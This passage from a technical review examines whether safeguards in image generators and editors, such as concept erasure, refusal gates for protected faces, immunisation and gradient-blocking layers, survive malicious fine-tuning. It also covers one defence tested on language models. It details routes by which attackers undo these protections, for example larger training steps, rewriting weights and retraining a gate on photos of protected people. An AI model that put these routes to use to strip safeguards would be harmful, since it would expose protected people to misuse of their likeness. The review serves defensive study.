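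‖P_C ∇L‖ ≥ 2 √(1 − ᾱ_t) · √γ

Since ᾱ_t falls towards 0 as noise is added, this minimum is largest when the picture is mostly noise.

**The curvature.** How far the weights then move depends on how quickly the slope of the loss changes along the way. In a narrow valley, a short step reaches the bottom. In a shallow one, the weights must travel much further before the loss stops falling. For a loss of this form, the best step length is the slope divided by the curvature. The curvature along C is at most 2(ᾱ_t λ + 1 − ᾱ_t), where λ is the largest variance of the fine-tuning pictures in C. Dividing the first bound by this gives:

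‖movement in C‖ ≥ √(1 − ᾱ_t) · √γ / (ᾱ_t λ + 1 − ᾱ_t)

The paper's main text gives twice this value, but the proof in its appendix supports only the smaller one. If ᾱ_t is 0.75 and γ is 1, the movement is at least 0.5 when λ is 1 and at least 1.54 when λ is 0.1. The minimum movement is thus about three times as large in a direction along which the fine-tuning pictures hardly vary.

The result assumes a linear model, complete erasure beforehand and a single step of the best possible length. Suriyakumar and colleagues say it remains open whether anything similar holds for nonlinear models, which include every practical image generator.

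Even within the linear model, the bounds explain less than they seem to. Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that any overlap is enough to cause resurgence. But γ is a smallest eigenvalue, which means that it measures the worst-aligned direction, and it drops to zero if even one fine-tuning direction is at right angles to C. The bound then guarantees nothing. The gradient also has an exact value under the same assumptions:

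P_C ∇L = −2 √(1 − ᾱ_t) · P_C

This expression doesn't depend on the fine-tuning pictures. The added noise has a component in every direction, so training teaches the model to predict noise in C whatever the pictures show. Overlap with the new pictures doesn't cause the weight change here.

Moving the weights also doesn't necessarily bring back the concept. If the fine-tuning pictures do not vary along C at all, λ is 0. With ᾱ_t at 0.75, the weight in that direction then moves from 0 to 2, further than in either example above. But the model has learned to remove everything along C as noise, which is the opposite of drawing the erased person. The analysis shows that the weights move away from where erasure left them, but not that they return to their values before erasure.

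### An example in two dimensions

Overlap is still a useful idea for real networks, because the same weights help to draw many subjects. Imagine a model with two weights. Moving along the horizontal axis restores the erased ability, and moving along the vertical axis improves the new task. Suppose each training step pushes the weights with a constant gradient of length 1, at 80 degrees to the horizontal axis. The component along that axis is cos 80°, or 0.17. After 100 steps of size 0.05, the model has moved:

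100 × 0.05 × 0.17 ≈ 0.87

(The product uses the unrounded cosine, 0.1736.) The model has moved 4.92 along the vertical axis, so nearly all the training went into the new task. Yet if erasure had shifted the model by 1 along the horizontal axis, fine-tuning would have reversed most of that shift.

Real gradients shrink as the loss falls, and curvature determines how quickly. If the horizontal gradient starts at 0.17 and falls by 1 for each unit of movement, the model moves 0.17 within 100 steps and stops. If the gradient falls by only 0.1 per unit, the model moves 0.68 in the same 100 steps. A weak gradient therefore lasts longer, and moves the model further, in a direction with low curvature.

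The angle determines whether fine-tuning restores the ability or erases it further. At 100 degrees instead of 80, the overlap is equally large, but the model moves 0.87 away from recovery. A chance alignment would be equally likely to help or hurt recovery, and its effect would usually be tiny. With a million weights, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.001, so the same 100 steps would move the model only 0.005 either way. Substantial recovery therefore needs updates that consistently move the weights toward it. Training on portraits of strangers could plausibly provide them, since a generator probably uses many of the same weights to draw all faces.

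Kodama and colleagues looked for such a push in their small networks. When training on unrelated rules revived the erased one, about 99% of the movement in the relevant weights lay along the line of the original erasure. A random direction would average 42% for a rule with four inputs. But the weights for rules that nobody had erased showed almost the same alignment, so the 99% figure may partly reflect how these networks train.

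In larger models, recovery also seems to depend on which weights the erasure changed. In *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026) fine-tuned erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 in ten stages, starting with subjects close to the erased one. Golf balls erased with ESD-U returned at the first stage, but those erased with ESD-X didn't return until the fourth. Van Gogh's style returned at the sixth stage when erased with ESD-U and did not return when erased with ESD-X. Aladawi and colleagues suggest that ordinary fine-tuning updates the same weights as ESD-U and so can directly reverse its changes.

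This complicates the suppression account. In the experiment with added signals, cats returned far more often after ESD-X than after ESD-U, so ESD-X apparently left more of the concept intact, yet it was slower to fail under fine-tuning. How much of a concept remains in the model is therefore a separate matter from what fine-tuning acts on. The explanation also rests on only two concepts, and erased celebrities returned readily even when ESD had changed mainly the cross-attention layers.

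### From erased concepts to a refusal gate

A refusal gate is the part of an editor that spoils the edit when a photo shows a protected person. The suppression account fits it almost by construction, because the editor behind the gate can edit anyone's face. No published experiment appears to have tested how fine-tuning changes such a gate, so what follows is inference from the mechanisms above.

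When a developer trains the gate, the loss has two parts:

L = L_edit + L_refuse

The loss L_edit rises when an ordinary edit goes wrong, and the loss L_refuse rises when the model edits a protected person. Someone who later fine-tunes the editor on ordinary portraits uses only L_edit. That loss would not rise even if the refusal disappeared completely, so nothing in the training would correct the weights to restore it.

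The refusal can survive fine-tuning even if nothing in the training maintains it. Weights that affect only photos of protected people receive zero gradient from portraits of anyone else, so they don't change unless the training software also shrinks all weights slightly at each step, as many programs do. Training can still weaken the refusal by changing weights that the gate shares with ordinary editing, or through portraits of ordinary people who partly trigger the gate.

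Suppose the gate uses the common S-shaped logistic curve to compute a value g from the face, where 0 means a normal edit and 1 means a full refusal. The sensitivity of g to a change in the gate's input is then g(1 − g). For most people g might be 0.001, which gives a sensitivity of about 0.001. For someone who resembles a protected person, g might be 0.1, which gives 0.09. If other factors are equal, training on the lookalike's portrait therefore changes the gate about ninety times as strongly. The gate slightly spoils the lookalike's edit, so training lowers g to improve it. Raising g doesn't improve the edit of any ordinary portrait, so these small changes add up instead of cancelling out.

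A developer can freeze the gate so that training leaves its parameters unchanged, but training can still change the rest of the editor. Earlier layers may send the gate different signals, and later layers may learn to make good pictures from spoiled signals. Ordinary portraits don't produce fully spoiled signals, so benign fine-tuning would teach the later layers this only by accident. An attacker with photos of protected people could deliberately train them to do it.

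That attack could work if the gate only shifts the signal, because later layers could learn to undo the shift, but not if the gate flattens the signal completely. In either case, anyone who has the weights can reverse the freezing, because it is a choice made during training.

*IDGuard* computes the gate's scale and shift from the face, which moves the refusal into the weights of the network that computes them. That network uses the same weights for every face. If they remain trainable, fine-tuning on portraits of ordinary people can also change the scale and shift for a protected person.

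If the gate and its ID Extractor are frozen and the extractor reads the photo directly, benign fine-tuning cannot change the scale and shift for any photo, and the later layers become the main weakness. A gate that takes identity from the editor's own internal signals is more exposed, because training the earlier layers changes its input. A tester could check this by fine-tuning one copy of an editor on lookalikes of protected people and another on an equal number of dissimilar faces. Fine-tuning on lookalikes should weaken a trainable gate faster, and freezing the gate and its extractor should remove most of the difference.

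## Can a model be trained in advance to resist malicious fine-tuning?

Anyone who has a model's weights can unfreeze a frozen part, so a developer who wants a safeguard to last has to make the weights hard to retrain. Several methods, known as immunisation, search for weights that work normally at release but respond badly to harmful fine-tuning. Immunisation can greatly increase the number of pictures and training steps an attacker needs, but fairly simple changes to the attack can remove much of the protection. Nearly all the tests concern sexual images, artistic styles or objects rather than people's faces.

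### Rehearsing the attack

Ordinary safety training adjusts a model according to what it does now. Immunisation adjusts it according to what it would do after an attack, which requires one optimisation inside another:

inner level: θ′ = Tune(θ, harmful pictures)

outer level: choose θ to minimise L_keep(θ) − λ · L_attack(θ′)

Here θ are the weights the developer will release, and θ′ are the weights after a simulated attacker has fine-tuned a copy. L_attack is the copy's error on the harmful task, and it has a minus sign because the developer wants this error to be high. L_keep is the released model's error on ordinary requests, and λ sets the balance between the two goals.

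In each round, a program copies the current model and fine-tunes the copy for a few steps on pictures of the forbidden subject. It tests the copy on other pictures of that subject and works out which changes to the original weights would have made this fine-tuning less effective. It then makes a small change of that kind to the original, along with one that preserves ordinary performance, and discards the copy.

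Suppose a model's skill at drawing a forbidden subject is the product u · v, where 0 means no skill and 1 means full skill. The attacker trains only u, much as someone using LoRA trains only the added matrices. The error is (1 − uv)². At first u is 0 and v is 1, so the model has no skill. One training step with a learning rate of 0.1 raises both u and the skill to 0.2.

At this point the slope of the error with respect to v is −2u(1 − uv), or −0.32, so lowering v makes the attack less successful. An outer step of size 0.5 lowers v from 1 to 0.84. The released model's skill is still 0, but the same attack now raises it only to 0.14. If many rounds lowered v to 0.1, the attack would raise the skill only to 0.002.

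The example also shows two possible weaknesses. If other subjects depend on v, the model becomes harder to fine-tune for them too. And an attacker who takes steps a hundred times larger gets back to a skill of 0.2, because the low v only slows learning.

### IMMA

*IMMA* (Zheng and Yeh, 2023) applied this idea to text-to-image models, changing only the cross-attention layers. Running a full attack in every round would take too long, so the simulated attacker takes one training step per round and carries its progress into the next. When Zheng and Yeh left out the simulated attack and just maximised the error, the model also produced poor pictures after fine-tuning on a different subject.

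IMMA was tested on ten copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4, each with a different kind of object erased by ESD. After erasure, a classifier recognised the erased object in 1.3% of pictures on average. Fine-tuning with LoRA raised this to 45.5% without IMMA but only to 2.2% with it. However, IMMA also made the model much worse at drawing other objects, with recognition of the other nine kinds falling from 70.6% to 49.3%. This is probably largely because IMMA's objective has no L_keep term.

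Another test is closer to the problem of protecting a person. Zheng and Yeh tried to stop the model from learning one particular object, such as a certain purse, from four to six photos. They measured the protection as a relative gap in similarity to the real object:

gap = (similarity without protection − similarity with protection) / similarity without protection

The gap is the percentage by which IMMA lowers similarity, so a drop from 0.8 to 0.6 is a gap of 25%. Measured with DINO, a similarity measure, the average gap for ten objects was 37% against Textual Inversion, which teaches the model a new word without changing its other weights, and only 12% against DreamBooth. The DreamBooth gap was negative for two of the objects, but DreamBooth had failed to learn those objects even without IMMA.

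### Patronus

Patronus, which Li and colleagues built for Stable Diffusion, combines immunisation with a refusal and a training term that preserves ordinary performance. They separately protect the diffusion module and the decoder that expands the module's compressed picture, and leave the text encoder unchanged.

**The conditional decoder.** The decoder learns to expand safe pictures as usual and to turn unsafe ones into blanks. If E is the encoder that compresses a picture x and D is the decoder, training minimises:

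L = α · ‖D(E(x_safe)) − x_safe‖² + β · ‖V(D(E(x_unsafe))) − V(blank)‖²

V is a network that converts a picture into visual features. Comparing features is less strict than requiring every pixel to be black and interferes less with ordinary decoding. Compressed pictures from the diffusion module differ somewhat from those the encoder makes, so Li and colleagues train the decoder on both. The decoder never receives the prompt, so its refusal does not depend on particular words.

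The aligned diffusion module learns to predict zero noise for unsafe pictures, so the noise stays in place during generation.

**The fine-tuning-resistance loss.** Each part then goes through simulated attacks. In every round, the program picks an attack at random from a collection with different training algorithms, step sizes and batch sizes, and runs it for 20 steps. After each step it measures how far the attacked copy has moved away from refusing:

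L_resist = Σ distance(output of M_k for unsafe pictures, refusal), for k = 1 to 20

L_total = γ · L_resist + λ · L_ordinary

M_k is the attacked copy after k steps. The refusal target is a blank picture for the decoder and a prediction of zero noise for the diffusion module. Li and colleagues chose these fixed targets because training that only maximises the attacker's error is hard to stabilise. To save memory, the program calculates the gradient at the attacked copy's weights and applies it to the original weights. It also recalculates γ and λ in each round so that progress on one goal doesn't undo progress on the other. Over 1,500 rounds, the developer runs 30,000 simulated attack steps for each protected part.

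The refusal worked well before any fine-tuning. Li and colleagues tested three sets of prompts meant to produce sexual images. They generated five images per prompt and counted an attack as successful if human raters judged any of the five unsafe.

| Prompt collection | Unprotected model | ESD | Patronus |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 40% | 9% | 3% |
| SneakyPrompt | 47% | 5% | 3% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 85% | 28% | 1% |

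Patronus also withstood the fine-tuning attack that broke ESD in one step and SafeGen within ten. Its CLIP score for unsafe prompts stayed around 17.5, close to the score of a black picture.

Li and colleagues also ran harder tests on one part at a time. In one, they restored the original diffusion module and attacked only the protected decoder. With the most effective of five training algorithms, the protected decoder's error on unsafe pictures fell from 0.050 after 30 steps to 0.032 after 40 and 0.019 after 50. The last figure is about six times the original decoder's error of about 0.003, but the error was still falling fast.

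The tests with larger numbers of pictures probably used one of the weaker algorithms, which left an error of 0.155 after 50 steps. The published results of their standard run are identical to those of a run with that algorithm. The longer stress test, in which Patronus resisted attacks using up to 2,000 pictures and 500 steps, built on the same set-up, so a more efficient attack might succeed with fewer pictures or steps than these limits suggest.

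The diffusion module's protection was less clear. Li and colleagues put the original decoder back and fine-tuned the protected diffusion module on 3,000 unsafe pictures with captions. Two of the five algorithms brought the module's error close to that of the unprotected model, although Li and colleagues say the error remained slightly higher and the model still could not make unsafe pictures. If a model's original decoder is already public, an attacker can put it back without training, so the diffusion module is the only defence.

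Patronus had little measurable effect on ordinary pictures. FID was 23.6, compared with 23.4 for the unprotected model, and the protected model wrongly refused 1% of ordinary requests. These requests were for everyday scenes, which are easy to tell apart from sexual images. Li and colleagues do not report whether users could still fine-tune the protected model for harmless purposes, which is a main reason to release open weights. Most of their experiments cover sexual images, with smaller tests on suggestive pictures and weapons, and none covers a person's identity.

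### GIFT

Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025), in *GIFT*, set out to reduce the damage that IMMA does to safe subjects. GIFT also has two levels, but the inner level trains on safe pictures and does not simulate an attacker. The program alternates between two steps:

safe step: θ′ = θ − a · ∇L_safe(θ)

immunising step: ψ″ = ψ′ − b · ∇L_immunise(ψ′)

The safe step uses the ordinary training loss and can change the whole diffusion network, whose weights are θ. The immunising step changes only the cross-attention weights ψ. The numbers a and b are the step sizes. The loss for the immunising step has two parts:

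L_immunise = −L_diffusion(harmful pictures) + β · Σ ‖z_j − noise_j‖²

The first part makes the model worse at predicting noise in harmful pictures. The second pushes z_j, the signals leaving layer j, towards random numbers with the same mean and spread. An output cannot contain more information about the input than the signals that produced it, so destroying information in those signals also limits the information in the output. Spoiling only the output can leave much of the information in the internal signals, which might make recovery easy.

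This second part comes from RepNoise, a defence for language models. Qi, Wei and others retested RepNoise and found that small changes to the attack overcame its apparent robustness. This is a reason to be cautious about GIFT, although GIFT protects a different kind of model and adds other training terms.

Abdalla and colleagues argue that the order of the steps helps preserve safe subjects. Each immunising step starts where the safe step ended, so its size and direction depend on the safe step. Suppose the slope of L_immunise for one weight is 1 and its curvature is 2. If the safe step moves the weight by −0.1, the slope becomes 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and the immunising step is 20% shorter. They derive this correction for the cross-attention weights, but the derivation does not show how large the effect is. Regular training on safe pictures would probably preserve much of the model's quality on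 safe subjects even if the correction were negligible.

The GIFT experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and covered 26 specific objects, ten artistic styles and sexual images, with separate pictures for immunisation and attack. Average similarity scores showed that GIFT resisted DreamBooth less strongly than IMMA did on the objects. But a model immunised with GIFT against one object could still learn a safe one, such as a bass guitar, about as well as an unprotected model. IMMA scored much lower on the safe objects.

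In the test with Van Gogh's style, the GIFT model produced only noise for about the first 600 steps of fine-tuning. It then began to copy the attacker's training pictures but still failed to paint a cat in the same style. Abdalla and colleagues count this as successful protection because the model had not learned to apply the style to new subjects. If the training pictures showed a person, similar copying would reproduce the person's face, though not yet in the new scenes that most attackers want.

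Abdalla and colleagues immunised the model against sexual images, then fine-tuned it for another 1,000 steps on a harmless prompt. Afterwards, it was better at both learning safe subjects and resisting malicious fine-tuning. This is surprising, because harmless fine-tuning weakens many other safeguards. The evidence consists of sample pictures, and they leave the explanation to future work.

The GIFT paper notes that the developer needs representative pictures of the harmful subject, and that quality may suffer when safe and harmful subjects look alike. GIFT also protects against only one subject at a time, and no test involved a person's identity.

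### Attackers whom the developer did not simulate

Once the weights are public, the attacker chooses the training pictures, captions and method, and can also alter the weights before training begins. Good results against a simulated attack may therefore be weak evidence that the model would resist a real one.

There is some evidence on how all three methods handle unfamiliar attacks. Zheng and Yeh immunised a model against DreamBooth and attacked it with Textual Inversion, then did the reverse, and their sample pictures show the protection holding both times. GIFT's training does not depend on any attack method, and Abdalla and colleagues' sample pictures show GIFT also blocking LoRA. The evidence for Patronus is numerical. The most effective unfamiliar training algorithm reduced the decoder's error to 0.022, about the same as the most effective familiar one. The other two unfamiliar algorithms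 made little progress, but this is weaker evidence because one of the familiar algorithms made little progress too.

An evaluation by a separate team, *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), is much less favourable. It tested IMMA, its multi-subject successor MIMA, and two other methods, CLAMP and CONDNUM. CLAMP is meant to keep harmful fine-tuning ineffective over thousands of steps. Chris Thomas is listed as an author of both CLAMP and the evaluation, so CLAMP's poor results were not reported only by rival researchers.

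The team immunised Stable Diffusion 1.4 against five artists' styles, then varied the attack. The table gives the similarity gap, averaged over the artists and three similarity measures. A gap of zero means protection made no difference.

| Attack | IMMA | CLAMP |
|---|---|---|
| As in the original evaluations | 20.0% | 29.5% |
| Pictures from another source | 13.3% | 21.3% |
| Different captions | 9.1% | 23.6% |
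| Pictures altered to suit the protected model | 12.6% | 23.5% |
| Larger training steps | 3.5% | 9.2% |
| Weights rewritten without changing the output | 8.1% | 9.6% |

Rewriting the weights works because different weights can produce the same pictures but respond differently to training. In the earlier example, only the product u · v affects the picture, so an attacker could enlarge v and shrink u by the same factor. The released model would produce the same pictures as before, but training u would have a greater effect.

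MIMA did worst against larger steps. Its average gap fell from 20.8% to −5.3%, meaning the protected models learned the styles better than the unprotected one did. CONDNUM, which slows the training of an image classifier's last layer, also lost most of its effect on a collection of car photos when the attacker changed the training algorithm. The gap fell from 35.6% to 10.1%.

Li, Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to overfitting, meaning that immunisation adapts too closely to the simulated attacker. However, simulating the new attack during immunisation did not restore the protection, which suggests that overfitting is not the whole explanation. When the attacker changed the captions, IMMA's average gap was 8.8% after immunising with five captions, compared with 9.1% after immunising with one. The team also immunised models against a moderately larger step size and attacked them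 with that same size. IMMA's gap was 6.0%, compared with 6.8% without this preparation, and CLAMP's was 14.7%, compared with 20.6%.

Larger steps therefore seem to make an attack stronger as well as unfamiliar. Patronus's varied simulations could prepare a model for unfamiliar attacks without making it strong enough to resist them, but the evaluation did not include Patronus or GIFT. Patronus simulates 20 steps per round where IMMA simulates one, and GIFT does not simulate fine-tuning, so neither would necessarily fail in the same way. Both still assume that the attacker starts from the fixed, released weights, and neither paper reports a test in which the attacker rewrites those weights first.

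### Protecting a person's identity

IMMA is the only one of the three methods whose designers tested it on faces. Zheng and Yeh immunised a model against learning a particular person's face, then tried to teach it that face with a LoRA version of DreamBooth. The published pictures no longer resemble the person, but they report no face-recognition scores. They also tested a generator that learns a new face, not an editor that refuses to alter an uploaded photo.

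Immunising an editor that refuses to edit protected people is probably harder than immunising a model against learning an unfamiliar style, because the editor can already edit faces. Making that ability hard to train would also obstruct users who want to improve the editor for ordinary portraits.

A developer could adapt the objective by simulating attacks on each protected person p:

inner level: θ′_p = Tune(θ, some photos of p)

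outer level: choose θ to minimise L_keep(θ) + λ · average of Success(θ′_p, other photos of p)

An attack succeeds to the extent that the attacked editor carries out requested edits while keeping the person recognisable. The simulated attacks should also include training on one protected person and testing on another.

L_keep would need photos of relatives and lookalikes. Patronus assumes that safe and unsafe pictures are clearly distinguishable, which is reasonable for street scenes and sexual images but not for two similar faces. The developer would also have to check that users can still improve the immunised editor by fine-tuning it on ordinary portraits.

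Updating the list of protected people would take a lot of computation if every new name required another set of simulated attacks. *IDGuard*'s separate identity layer might make this unnecessary. During training, the developer could give the layer a different list in each round and simulate an attack on that list. The aim would be to make the mechanism that handles any listed person resistant to malicious fine-tuning, so that the developer could add people later without retraining.

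## Can the updates that would restore a person be blocked or diverted?

Immunisation prepares a model's weights to resist an attack but does not control the attacker's training. Other defences act on the gradients that determine each training step. One removes part of each gradient, another sends suspicious training to a spare copy of the model, and a third sets the gradients from forbidden examples to zero. These defences work only if the defender runs the training or keeps part of the model out of the attacker's reach. Someone who downloads all the weights can usually train them without these restrictions.

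### Removing part of each update

Projected Gradient Unlearning began as a way to make a classifier forget some training pictures without harming its other knowledge. Hoang, Rana and colleagues (2023), in *Learn to Unlearn for Deep Neural Networks*, rely on the fact that a layer multiplies its input by its weights. If a change to the weights is at right angles to an input, the layer's output for that input stays the same. Their program records the inputs that each layer receives from the pictures the classifier should still recognise, and finds the main directions in which those inputs lie. It then removes these protected directions from every gradient G:

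G′ = G − G M Mᵀ

The columns of M are the protected directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others.

Suppose a layer has two weights, the gradient is (2, 1) and the only protected direction is (0.6, 0.8). Their dot product is 2, so the protected part of the gradient is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), and removing it leaves (0.8, −0.6). The table shows how much one training step of size 0.1 changes the layer's output for three inputs.

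| Input | Change without projection | Change with projection |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4), in the protected direction | −1.0 | 0 |
| (4, −3), at right angles to it | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| (1, 0), in between | −0.2 | −0.08 |

The projection stops the layer from changing its response to the first input and doesn't affect the second. The third input lies partly in the protected direction, so its output changes only 40% as much as it would otherwise. The program protects directions, strongest first, until they account for a chosen share γ of the total strength.

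Hoang and colleagues used projection to make a classifier forget 500 pictures from one category. It then misclassified 9.86% of the test pictures, compared with 9.78% for a classifier retrained without those 500. Forgetting took 88 seconds, while retraining took 17 minutes. This shows that projection can preserve what a model should keep while it forgets something else, but they did not try to restore the forgotten pictures.

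Aladawi and colleagues use the same formula to strengthen an erasure in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They take the protected directions from subjects that look like the erased one, such as pearls, eggs and ping-pong balls when the erased subject is a golf ball. If ESD erased the subject, they continue ESD's training for another 100 steps and project each gradient. The procedure takes about six minutes.

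The algorithm does not guarantee that the erasure survives later fine-tuning, although the paper states that it "ensures that subsequent fine-tuning cannot undo the achieved erasure". It projects gradients only during the defender's 100 steps and then returns ordinary weights. Anyone who later fine-tunes those weights computes new gradients, which standard training software does not project. The guarantee would hold only if the defender controlled the later fine-tuning and projected the gradient at every step.

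The test results suggest that the extra training still sometimes makes the weights more resistant. Aladawi and colleagues again used the ten-stage fine-tuning test that George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025) introduced in *The Illusion of Unlearning*. They counted a concept as having returned once a classifier recognised it in at least 30% of pictures and its CLIP score came close to the original model's. They also tested Meta-Unlearning, which simulates attacks in advance and takes about two hours. The table gives the results for concepts erased with ESD-U, a version of ESD.

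| | No further defence | Projected training | Meta-Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style returns | Stage 6 | Never | Stage 7 |
| Highest recognition rate | 71.4% | 28.6% | 35.2% |
| Golf balls return | Stage 1 | Stage 4 | Never |
| Highest recognition rate | 75.0% | 40.0% | 22.5% |

The success with Van Gogh is narrow, because 28.6% is just below the 30% limit. It also depended on γ, since the style never returned when γ was 0.5 or 0.7 but returned at stage 8 when γ was 0.3 or 0.9. When ESD-X had erased the golf balls, projected training made no difference at any value of γ.

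The main comparisons do not include a run of the same 100 training steps without projection, so part of the benefit may come from more ESD training. They also cover only one style and one object. Aladawi and colleagues did not test any people, although George and colleagues had included erased celebrities in their tests.

### Sending the attack to a decoy

*ROVER* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) protects EG3D, a three-dimensional face generator from the older adversarial family. EG3D draws each face from a latent code, a list of numbers that a separate network computes from a photo. As with GUIDE, erasing a person means training the generator to draw somebody else from that person's code. The defender can erase several people in turn.

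In the attack considered here, the attacker submits another training request for someone already erased and supplies a picture that closely resembles that person as the replacement face. Training then teaches the generator to draw the erased person again.

For every request, the **similarity filter** computes the cosine similarity between the latent codes of the person's photo and the replacement picture. If the similarity is below 0.5, the filter treats the request as a genuine one to erase someone and sends it to ordinary erasure. If the similarity is higher, it treats the request as an attack and sends it to the decoy described below.

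The results depended on this threshold. After an attack, the average face similarity between the erased person and the generator's picture was 0.05 at a threshold of 0.5, but 0.25 at 0.3 and 0.21 at 0.7. A low threshold probably sends some genuine requests to the decoy, so those people stay in the generator, and a high one probably lets some attacks through.

**The constraint for several people.** Erasing a second person can partly undo the erasure of the first, because both use the same weights. Huang, Chen and colleagues therefore want each change to the weights to be at right angles to what came before. They add this penalty to the training loss, multiplied by 0.01:

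penalty = ‖Δθ − [(θ · Δθ) / ‖θ‖²] θ‖²

Here θ are the weights before the latest request, and Δθ is the change that request makes to them. The formula subtracts the part of Δθ that points in the same direction as θ and penalises the rest.

The printed formula does the opposite of what the text describes. If θ is (3, 0), a change of (0, 2), which is at right angles to θ, receives a penalty of 4, while a change of (1, 0), in the same direction, receives none. The formula also compares the change with the earlier weights, although the purpose is to avoid conflict with earlier changes. This may be a misprint, but a developer could not safely build the defence from the published formula.

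ROVER retained its erasures better than GUIDE as the number of people grew. Its average similarity after the third, fourth and fifth requests was 0.09, 0.12 and 0.15, compared with 0.17, 0.19 and 0.23 for GUIDE. However, both averages rose by 0.06 over these requests, so ROVER started with a lower similarity but did not slow the increase.

*Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Lee, 2026) separately supports the general idea. It found that keeping weight changes at right angles to the directions of nearby concepts substantially improved repeated erasure. The method is meant to preserve concepts similar to the erased one, and does not address an attacker who wants to restore the erased concept.

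When the filter detects an attack, the program copies the generator as a decoy and freezes the original. The attacker's training then changes only the copy, and the attacker sees the person's face return in the copy's pictures.

Huang, Chen and colleagues made three requests in a row and used the third for the relearning attack. For ordinary erasure, they took the replacement faces from random codes, the generator's training photos, or another photo collection called CelebAHQ. The table shows similarity to the erased person, so a lower score means better protection.

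| Replacement faces | GUIDE, before attack | GUIDE, after | ROVER, before attack | ROVER, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Training collection | 0.12 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| CelebAHQ | 0.14 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

GUIDE's scores show that a relearning attack can restore an erased face almost completely. ROVER's unchanged scores are much less informative, because they come from the frozen original, which the attack did not train. GUIDE's scores would presumably not change either if someone froze its generator and attacked a copy.

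The decoy copy protects the shared original for other users, but it does not stop the attacker from misusing the erased person's face. Anyone who can keep using the copy can make pictures of that person.

An experiment without the decoy is a better test of whether the weights themselves resist an attack. With the CelebAHQ faces, the similarity after the attack was 0.21, far below GUIDE's 0.89. For photos of the same person that the defender had not used in erasure, it was 0.34, compared with 0.20 for the complete system. This suggests that the penalty offers some resistance, although the attack apparently used the defender's training objective with the penalty still in it. Attackers who write their own training program can leave the penalty out.

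ROVER works only if the defender runs the fine-tuning, because the filter must receive each request and the program must select which copy of the generator the request will change. Neither is possible if the attacker downloads the original generator and trains it elsewhere.

### Setting the gradient to zero

The third defence uses the function x³, whose slope is 3x². The slope is 3 when x is 1, 0.03 when x is 0.1, and zero when x is zero. During training, a program works backwards from the error in the output, multiplying by the slope of each operation it passes through. If forbidden examples produce an x of zero at a cubic operation, the layers before it receive no gradient from those examples and can't learn from them, however large the error is.

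Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Immunity*, build a layer that extends this idea to signals with many numbers. If h is the incoming signal, written as a row, the layer returns:

output = (h W hᵀ) h

The bracket is a single number that rescales the whole signal. W is a fixed matrix that keeps only the directions absent from forbidden examples, so both h W and the gradient are zero for those examples.

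Suppose every forbidden signal has the form (a, 0). W then sets the first number to zero and keeps the second. A forbidden signal of (2, 0) gives h W = (0, 0), so no gradient passes. A permitted signal of (1, 2) gives h W = (0, 2), the bracket equals 4, and the output is (4, 8).

The later parts of the model need the original signal, (1, 2), so an inverse adapter after the cubic layer reverses the rescaling. For a single number, the adapter takes the cube root. In the example, it divides (4, 8) by 4 to recover (1, 2). On 500 harmless inputs, the two models tested always gave the same most likely next word or word fragment as their unprotected versions.

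However, the inverse adapter should also reverse the cubic layer's effect on the gradient. At x = 0.1, the cube has a slope of 0.03 and the cube root that follows has a slope of 33.3, so their product is 1. The same holds for the many-number version whenever the bracket is above zero, because the final output equals the original input. The cubic layer can therefore weaken the gradient only if the signal is exactly zero in the relevant directions or the software handles the adapter's slope specially.

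Signals from real examples are almost never exactly zero in this sense, and the experiments use an explicit rule to block the gradient. A program computes r = ‖h W‖ / ‖h‖, the share of the signal's length that lies in the directions W keeps, and sets the gradient to zero if r is at or below a threshold. In practice, the defence is mainly a detector and an instruction to stop learning, with the cubic layer as its theoretical motivation.

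Huang, Zeng and colleagues tested the layer only on two language models, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. They placed it after the last transformer layer, where h is the model's internal signal for each word or word fragment. The forbidden examples were harmful questions with harmful answers, 100 from each of three collections.

The next table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model fulfilled. Antibody is a rival defence that trains the model before release and doesn't need a protected part. The last column gives the share of harmless examples whose gradients passed the threshold.

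| Model and collection | Before attack | After, no defence | After, Antibody | After, cubic layer | Harmless examples passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, JailbreakBench | 4% | 55% | 4% | 4% | 100% |
| Qwen, HarmfulBench | 5% | 29% | 19% | 5% | 100% |
| Qwen, BeaverTails-H | 7% | 21.5% | 13.5% | 7% | 79% |
| Llama, JailbreakBench | 1% | 74% | 0% | 1% | 100% |
| Llama, HarmfulBench | 4% | 37% | 13% | 4% | 100% |
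| Llama, BeaverTails-H | 3.5% | 78% | 7% | 3.5% | 69% |

The perfect record follows almost entirely from the test's setup. The threshold was the highest value of r among the defender's harmful examples, which included everything the attacker trained on, so the program blocked every gradient from the attack. The attacker also trained only the last five transformer layers, which all come before the gate and therefore received no gradient to learn from. Layers after the gate could still learn from forbidden examples, but the attack did not train any of them.

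A real attacker would probably use harmful examples that weren't used to build W. Such examples also tended to have low values of r, which is encouraging. But the method runs out of unused directions as the defender adds examples. The exact version could handle between 13 and 91 harmful examples, depending on the model and collection. A relaxed version uses the least-used directions instead. With the threshold set to block 95% of the harmful examples from BeaverTails, this version let all harmless examples through when W was built from about 200 harmful examples, but only a little over 60% when it was built from 500.

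A list of protected people would probably face a similar limit. The list would need photos of each person from many angles and in different light, and each added person may take up more directions. If the protected faces took up nearly all the directions that faces use, the gate would have few left for distinguishing them from other people's faces.

Later training can also make a fixed threshold unreliable. Huang, Zeng and colleagues continued training a protected Qwen model on examples unlike those they had used to set the threshold. With the smallest training steps, the gate still blocked all the harmful reference examples and passed 78% of the harmless ones. With larger steps it passed only 59% of the harmless ones, and with the largest it blocked nothing. The paper describes the new training data as harmless in one place and partly harmful in another, so it is unclear whether ordinary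 fine-tuning alone can cause this failure.

This kind of gate blocks only the gradients from forbidden examples, so even a perfect one would not prevent training on portraits of other people from restoring erased people.

### What this means for open weights

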